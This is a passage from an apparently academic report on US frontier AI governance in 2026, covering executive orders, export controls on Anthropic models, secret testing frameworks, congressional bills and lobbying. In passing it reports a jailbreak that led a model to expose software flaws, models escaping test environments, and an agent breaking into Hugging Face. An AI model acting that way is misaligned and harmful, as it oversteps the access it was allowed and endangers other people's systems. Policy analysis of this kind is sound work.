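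According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. A few days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the pro-Trump right had urged the president to make testing mandatory. A group in the administration that reportedly included Bessent wanted the order signed.

Reports differ on how much time the draft gave the government. Fortune (2026) says that companies could submit a model up to 90 days before release, whereas SiliconANGLE says at least 90 days. "Up to" would let a company offer a week, and "at least" would fix a three-month delay for any company that took part. Either way, long reviews need many reviewers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, or two a month:

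models under review at once = models submitted per month × months of review

90-day review: 2 × 3 = 6

30-day review: 2 × 1 = 2

Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that the draft had drawbacks, including that officials could favour particular companies when choosing who got early access, but they thought it was about as mild as a federal measure could be. They warned that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The Commerce Department issued its directive to Anthropic 17 days after they published this.

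### What Executive Order 14409 does

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after dropping the first. A law firm writing on Mondaq called the cut from 90 days to 30 the most important change and described it as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. Anthropic later said it had been working with the government on the approach for weeks, so at least one affected company had taken part before the public saw any text.

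The order that the White House published gave several departments 60 days to do two things. They had to develop the classified hacking test by which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would identify "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could do the following:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
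2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. Partners may then use the model for weeks before everyone else gets it, so a company that follows the whole process could delay its public launch by much more than a month. The order has no criteria for choosing partners, although early access lets a bank or software company repair its systems before its competitors can.

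Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing only under section 3 itself. It does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, officials defined "covered" too narrowly or the review was too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The agencies that test these models are therefore also customers for them, and so have a reason to want early access that is unrelated to protecting the public.

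### The directive to Anthropic

Accounts of what happened next disagree about the order of events. Another law firm's article on Mondaq says that the government set up its voluntary framework "almost simultaneously" in reaction to the trouble over Anthropic's Fable 5, and it confuses Mythos 5, a June model, with the preview from April. The published order and Anthropic's own notices settle the dates:

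- **2 June:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register on 5 June.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to some Glasswing partners.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm in Washington:** Anthropic receives the directive and shuts off both models.
- **26 June:** The government approves access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. On the same day, OpenAI starts its limited preview of GPT-5.6.
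- **30 June:** The Commerce Department lifts the controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returns.

Trump signed the order, which disclaimed mandatory licensing, ten days before his Commerce Department's directive took two models off the market. Had the directive come first, the order would look like an attempt to replace an emergency measure with a milder, routine process.

The department used export control law, which lets it require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export", so the directive also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq, and couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access. The department can impose such a requirement on a single company by letter, without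 public consultation, and had already done so to Nvidia over its chips.

Nobody had used these powers on an AI model in this way before. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the government was stretching laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model itself, so a court might find that nothing had been exported. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, filed a lawsuit.

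Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) was the first public account of the directive. The government's letter didn't detail its security concern, so Anthropic had to work out that it involved a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's security team had raised the matter with the White House. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped to lift the control once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

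In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that there had been little to fix. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that American licensing cannot stop. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though it had an obvious interest in reporting that.

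If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive removed a product used by hundreds of millions of people and reduced the danger very little. The government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check. It was already in court with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of its models, which leaves room to suspect that the dispute caused the directive. Nothing public shows that it did, and a published standard would have made this easier to rule out.

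Anthropic objected to the procedure but, in the same statement, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It also promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work beside government testers and computing power for their research. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. If officials adopt the scale, the companies will have written the test for when the government should intervene.

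### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of users. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. It also reports that on 24 June Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

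OpenAI announced that it was starting with a few "trusted partners" at the government's request and did not think this should become the long-term default. Nobody cited a law as the basis for the request. Axios called the partners government-approved, whereas OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI's wording leaves open whether officials could reject a partner.

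CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI could not have known how long the delay would last, because officials had not yet finished the framework meant to govern such cases.

### A framework that only participants may read

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through the final version with a larger group of companies. The White House did not intend to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that weren't invited didn't know the rules, and it was unclear whether allied governments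 could count as trusted partners.

Trump's order makes the hacking test secret, understandably, because developers who knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them, and detailed results might help attackers. The order does not make the framework secret. The framework is supposed to cover things like confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and how companies give officials access, and a government could publish most of this without helping a hacker. A White House official said only that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

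CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that outsiders could not settle, including which models the framework covers. The testers may also be releasing less information. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, published by Value the Markets, reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Value the Markets is an investment website, so the claim needs better support, but it would be consistent with how the White House treated the framework.

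Chinese companies know more than American companies about the test they must pass. China's standard is public, including the number of test questions, although its decisions on individual services are not open to much scrutiny.

### The accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September was public and dealt with how companies control their own models. It followed a summer in which models from several laboratories had broken out of their test environments. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed it and promised to make sure that their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign, and neither did Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak in Fable 5.

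The accord's text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the promises into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. For now, companies that break them face no penalty, and they don't have to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, which is also voluntary, the accord is not backed by binding law.

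Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It met the six companies on 3 December and agreed a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

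The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards that the auditors will check. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, and no date is set for completing an audit. Even so, the White House obtained a promise of outside auditing, a requirement that California and New York had dropped from their laws.

### Is "de facto licensing" the right name?

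The administration rejects the description of its practice as licensing. When a source told Axios that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". In the same report (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), the official argued that Trump's order bars mandatory licensing and that all testing is voluntary. OpenAI also described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

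This account fits Anthropic's case least well. The letter lifting the controls, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, states that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or transfer them to foreign nationals. A licence had therefore been required for 18 days. That was licensing in the ordinary legal sense, though it covered only two models from one company and, formally, only foreign users. Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That wording suggests the model needed the government's approval.

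OpenAI's case fits the phrase "de facto licensing" better. No law stopped the company from releasing GPT-5.6 in June, yet it limited the launch at the government's request, accepted further tests and waited. It may have agreed with some of the concerns, and Axios reports that it had been working with officials since before Anthropic's models went offline. But when OpenAI made its decision, the Commerce Department had ordered its main rival's best product off the market. Both sides knew what the government could do to a company that refused, which made the request harder to turn down.

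There is much less evidence for the period since August. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in September and November, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the company needed anyone's consent. Conner calls the whole arrangement a de facto licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues' view of the MONITOR Act implies the same. This description is plausible, but almost all the public evidence of companies waiting for officials comes from June and early July.

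Calling the arrangement licensing can also make it sound more orderly than it is. A company that applies for a real licence usually knows the criteria, gets a decision by some deadline and can appeal. Anthropic received a letter without reasons, and OpenAI received a request with no end date. Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047 and later advised the Trump White House, has described this kind of case-by-case government access as "opaque and essentially lawless". Opponents of licensing in 2023 had feared a powerful agency with rigid rules, but in 2026 the two companies lost some control over their releases without such an agency or any published rules.

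### Secrecy while people were watching

These decisions do not fit neatly into Gormley's typology. The president, a few senior officials and the security agencies made them, dealing privately with a handful of companies. AI was in the news all summer and concerned many voters in November, which should have brought in legislators, citizen groups and journalists as well. The participants resemble those in Gormley's "operating room" category, but the secrecy is more typical of his "board room" category.

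National security partly explains the secrecy. Governments have long kept weapons and intelligence work out of ordinary politics, even when the public cares about them, and the NSA's role and the classified test follow that tradition. The White House treated frontier models mainly as a hacking threat, which moved them into a field where secrecy is normal. Voters were also more interested in data centers and jobs than in who tests a model before release, so keeping the framework hidden did officials little political harm.

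Culpepper's theory doesn't explain the companies' results any better. Opponents of the first draft order stopped it with a few phone calls, although reporters were waiting for the ceremony. Three weeks later the Commerce Department shut down a leading company's best models, despite that company's expertise and months of cooperation. Business influence seems to have depended less on public attention than on who had reached the president or the Commerce Secretary most recently. Comparing the framework's July draft with the final text might show whether the companies did better on the technical details, but only the participants can make that comparison.

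## What did Congress propose once AI became an election issue?

The federal bills on frontier AI began as a deal between two House members. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, wanted national AI rules that would override state laws, but for months no Democrat would join him. According to the research institute LawAI, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then agreed to, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her. They published their draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

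### From one draft to many bills

The draft covered research grants, school curricula, teacher training and cybersecurity as well as frontier models. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, and any of them could have delayed it. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split it into 11 bills. In July, the Science Committee approved the ones assigned to it. Saxena says at one point that the committee approved all 11, but implies at another that some went to other committees. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

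For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, while leaving state rules on the use of AI in place. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose frontier AI bill had died in February after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

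Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from adding duties in three areas only: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names all three laws as targets. The bill also dropped the three-year limit, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that it would restrict states permanently.

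The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agent had broken into Hugging Face, but they must have written most of it before the admission. The printed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is time-stamped 10:56 am on 22 July, the morning after OpenAI's admission. The sponsors may still have been in a hurry, because the text refers to its numbered definitions by letter.

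Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to other people. It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which started inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act probably would have, because it lists "loss of control" of a model as a reportable incident without either condition.

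### What the July bill decided and what it left to others

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- **Large developers** have also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
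- **Very large developers** have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They must also retain an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed.

A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A developer that had spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models were.

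The think tank FAI explains that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the company's safety practices are good enough. They are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike aviation rules, the bill sets no maximum probability of disaster, so a model with large expected benefits could be allowed to carry more risk than one with small benefits. ARI objected that the developer would do this weighing first and would have strong commercial reasons to favour release.

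Congress would set the penalties itself, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that ignored one duty for 30 days could owe $30 million, whereas California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would settle much of the remaining detail, and would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. These would cover the minimum contents of a safety framework, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties. Each organisation applying for a verifier's licence would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate.

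Most of the numbers in the bill are counts of deaths, dollars or days, which any legislator can argue about. For example, the bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is the compute threshold, which the sponsors took from earlier laws. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though the bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which Heim and Koessler give as a reason to lower a threshold.

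An earlier Senate bill would have given Congress even tighter control of the compute threshold. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing two years before, introduced the bill in 2025 to make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release. The Energy Secretary could have proposed a new definition of the models covered, but it would have taken effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

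The FRONTIER Act also covers emergencies like the one Anthropic faced in June. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 45 days and then, after a written finding, for 90 more. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. If the Act had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Fable 5 on those grounds, though it might have cited others.

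### Three texts in December

On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. On the same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Targeted News Service dates their discussion draft to 2 December. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act appeared in the Senate that week. Crowell & Moring report that Senator Mark Warner had already used the name "SAFE AI Act" in July for a separate proposal on testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

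The table relies mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues. "July" marks provisions of the first FRONTIER Act.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, with tiers by revenue and spending (July) | Frontier models; measure n/a | Advanced models; measure n/a |
| Who evaluates | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
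| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary (July) | Commerce Secretary | Regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Approval needed before release? | No | No, but models must meet federal standards | Yes |
| AI research done by AI | Disclosure and audits | CAISI can limit its pace and require human oversight | No direct limit |
| Liability | Civil penalties (July) | Developers liable for unintended harm to third parties | n/a |
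| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Starting dates | Rules after 180 days, frameworks after a year (July) | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | n/a |

The SAFE draft leaves the largest decisions to officials. CAISI could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on development inputs such as computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Congress itself would not decide how fast capabilities may grow. Measuring that growth takes specialists, but choosing a limit means weighing benefits such as faster medical research against the chance of losing control. Such a choice can pass for a technical one in Gormley's operating room.

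The MONITOR Act has officials decide on each model, and the FRONTIER Act leaves more of the judgement to verifiers. Congress does not itself write the tests or the pass marks in any of the three accounts. Gormley's typology predicts this for issues that are both salient and complex. Lavertu's finding that Congress writes more detailed laws on subjects voters follow has less support here. But that finding concerned enacted laws, and legislators can add a lot of detail before a final vote.

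Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the SAFE draft's biggest problem. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, the largest training runs will be eight times bigger when most of the duties begin:

4^1.5 = 8

But a shorter delay would give CAISI less time to hire evaluators and write the standards that almost everything else in the draft depends on.

### Why the sponsors gave up preemption

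In June, the leading House proposal would have overridden state laws. By December, none of the three texts would override a stronger state law. Trahan's revision uses "floor preemption", which means the federal rules override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Rep. Sara Jacobs described the SAFE draft as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

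The midterm result is the obvious explanation. In July Trahan was in the minority and could not get a bill to the floor without Republicans, who wanted preemption in return. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, enough to pass a bill there without Republican votes. Politico reported in November that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

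This resulted from how many seats each party held, which public attention to AI only partly explains. The exit poll covered AI and data centers but not the fate of SB 53, and nothing suggests that many voters were thinking about preemption. AI probably helped some Democrats win, so public attention may have influenced the clause indirectly.

The incidents of 2026 explain less. They persuaded more members that Congress should act, and *AI Legislative Status*, by the law firm Buchanan, describes many members as "scurrying" to pass safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in. But the FRONTIER Act introduced two days after OpenAI's admission still contained preemption, which stayed in the bill for almost four months.

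Opposition from the states and advocacy groups had already narrowed the clause by July. Even groups that praised the July bill asked for more. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to a release carried by Capitol Releases. These critics argued for a floor, and the election left Trahan free to accept one.

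Maloy doesn't fit this account, since she is a Republican and gained no bargaining power from a Democratic victory. She said the SAFE bill "leaves room for Utah" to set its own safeguards. In June, four months after the White House helped defeat Fiefia's bill, Utah Republicans had nominated him for the state senate over a sitting senator, with 69.5% of the vote. Republican support for state AI rules in Utah predates November, although Fiefia's primary also involved other issues.

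### New ideas or old drafts?

Most of the main provisions in the December texts have versions that were proposed before the campaign's last months, which suggests that the public's attention produced little new content.

| Provision in December | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Government testing as a condition of release | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 |
| Reports on AI that improves itself | Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 |
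| Licensed independent verifiers | First FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| Power to halt a dangerous model | First FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 |
| Monitors inside AI companies | Schiff's essay, September 2026 |

In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law requiring them at every company. Schiff's later MONITOR Act relies on outside organisations instead. The SAFE draft includes embedded evaluators, as does Dario Amodei's plan for legislation, published two days earlier.

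The limits on pace are arguably the newest part of the SAFE draft. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to tackle the subject directly. That is a slight overstatement, because Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed. The SAFE draft adds a limit that officials could adjust. The idea of pacing goes back at least to July, when employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. Representative George Whitesides then co-sponsored a bill to have CAISI monitor such research, according to his office.

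Public attention therefore seems to have moved existing ideas into stronger bills more than it produced new ideas. An approval requirement that had made little progress in 2025 was part of a major package by December 2026. The dates don't prove this, because members who wrote bills in June and July knew an election was coming and may already have been responding to voters.

### Who will handle AI in the new Congress?

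A sponsor can influence which committee gets a bill by choosing the department that would enforce it. Lieu's bill gives the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security and went to the Homeland Security Committee, while the FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. A special committee on AI would handle these subjects together, and the chairs of the existing committees would lose some control over them.

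Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee of both houses but lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not taken a public position.

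As majority leader in 2023, Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" where technology executives met senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that the secrecy helped stall later bills because neither reporters nor voters understood them. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Both the secrecy and the Republican withdrawal could have contributed, but closed meetings did not stop Congress from passing other technical laws.

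If the existing committees keep jurisdiction over AI, Maria Cantwell could have the most influence in the Senate. She is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and a likely chair. Her framework of 7 October would have NIST write safety standards and require independent audits before covered models are released, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework is closer to the SAFE and MONITOR texts than to the first FRONTIER Act.

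In November, House members from both parties also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Its chairs, Whitesides, Beyer and Moran, had all already backed frontier AI bills. The caucus plans to help write legislation and act as a rapid-response group after incidents, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Unlike a standing committee, it can't send a bill to the floor. But its members can agree on a text before the committees debate it, and a Republican co-chair may help find the votes Democrats will need.

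### Passing a law under divided government

Bills that have not become law expire when the old Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce these bills. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December, and Lieu wanted the kill switch bill passed before the new members arrived. Neither had happened by 4 December. The Senate Commerce Committee had postponed work on its own AI package in July because its members could not agree.

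In the next Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each house. Assuming that every Democrat voted for it and every member took part, they would need this many Republicans:

to end debate in the Senate: 60 − 56 = 4

to override a veto in the House: 290 − 259 = 31

to override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 56 = 11

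Trump has given little sign of wanting such a law. In September he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that some sceptical Republicans will help, but Maloy was the only one who formally backed any of the three December texts.

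Giving up preemption makes those extra votes harder to find, because Obernolte and much of the industry wanted a single national rulebook in exchange for audits and incident reports. If federal rules were only a floor, companies would have to follow them as well as any stricter state ones. The trade group CCIA says overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, although Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses adopt AI.

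Under a federal floor, someone must also decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) raises this question. If a state required faster incident reports than Congress did but imposed smaller fines, a court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Some members want audits, Schiff wants approval before release, and Sanders and Casar want a ban on superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November and is calling for federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. In early December, limits on chip exports to China had the clearest route into law of any AI measures. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding them to the defence bill that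 Congress passes every year.

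## Which actors have influence, and through which channels?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for binding limits on frontier AI developers, including his own company. OpenAI's founders made a similar appeal the same day. Both companies have lobbyists in regular contact with Congress and the White House, but Congress had not passed such a law by the end of that week.

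An actor has access when officials take its calls or show it drafts. Agreement means that the final rule matches what the actor wanted. Influence means that the rule would have been different without the actor. Influence is much harder to show than access or agreement, because it requires finding a request that came before the change and ruling out other reasons for the change.

### What experts count as capture

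*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The interviewees were mostly in the United States and included congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks and a foundation, but nobody then working for an AI developer. The paper defines regulatory capture as policy that harms the public interest as a result of industry influence, so lobbying that improves a law does not count.

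The first part is hard to apply, because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies, duties moved from developers to the firms that use their models, and higher compute thresholds. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the motive Stigler's theory predicts. Most did not think American AI policy had been captured yet.

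| Mechanism | Interviews that called it important (of 17) | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research or promote sympathetic researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what officials find out |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' respect for technical experts and famous executives |
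| Donations and gifts | 4 | Give to campaigns, offer speaking invitations |
| Private threats | 0 | Warn officials of lawsuits or bad publicity |

The counts show what experts worried about, not how well each mechanism works. They also predate the AI industry's first big election campaign, so donations would probably rank higher today.

### Supplying technical knowledge

Officials can learn some things about AI models only from the developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this information gap, together with fast innovation and concentrated resources, makes AI especially prone to capture. One of Wei's interviewees said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better data than their critics and can produce more of it. Business has the same advantage in Gormley's "board room".

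Businesses cite fewer sources than universities or civil society groups in their written comments on federal AI policy, which suggests that they don't gain influence by submitting more evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. At equal length, university comments cited 2.4 times as many sources as business comments, and civil society comments 2.3 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

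The result suggests that companies don't rely on the public channel to use an information advantage. They may still have one, because they may save their best evidence for private meetings. Tran and colleagues also left out more than 10,000 very short submissions, most of them from individuals, so the study provides little evidence about ordinary citizens.

To find out whether a comment changed anything, researchers have to compare submissions with final texts, because counting sources can't show this. There seems to be no large study of this kind on AI rules, but Tran and colleagues review the work on other subjects. Susan Webb Yackee and others found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more effect on final rules. Computer analyses of large numbers of comments have found weak links at best between what people ask for and what the rules contain. A study of 854 federal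 rules found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

Governments also have their own experts. Security agencies have an unusual advantage because their test for covered frontier models is classified, and companies and universities that haven't seen it can't submit a better version.

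### Drafting the text

Whoever writes the first draft of a rule has a lot of influence over it, because everyone else then argues about changes to that draft. Academics and safety researchers have had more of this influence than their budgets would suggest. They drafted the EU's Code of Practice and wrote the report behind California's SB 53. Officials chose them for both jobs, so the officials' preferences explain part of the result.

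Companies also do some of the drafting, and Anthropic and three others are now drafting a scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 still provides the clearest comparison between a company's requests and a final text, because legislators made several of the changes Anthropic requested within weeks and refused others.

Two of the bills in Congress would give some of this work to private verification organisations. Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private regulators much as they capture public ones. They compare this to finance before 2008, when supervisors and bankers moved in the same social circles and shared the same assumptions. One interviewee had already seen AI auditors speak at the same events as the companies they might audit.

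### Lobbying

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, which was 61% more than a year earlier. The amounts on their disclosure forms, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists them, add up to less:

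Nvidia $2.15 million + Anthropic $2.11 million + OpenAI $1.53 million = $5.79 million

Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. On the lower count, Meta alone spent slightly more than all three combined. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta's $5.9 million was the most of any Big Tech firm.

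The newer companies are catching up fast. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Six companies, including Alphabet and Meta, employed 307 lobbyists early in the year, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

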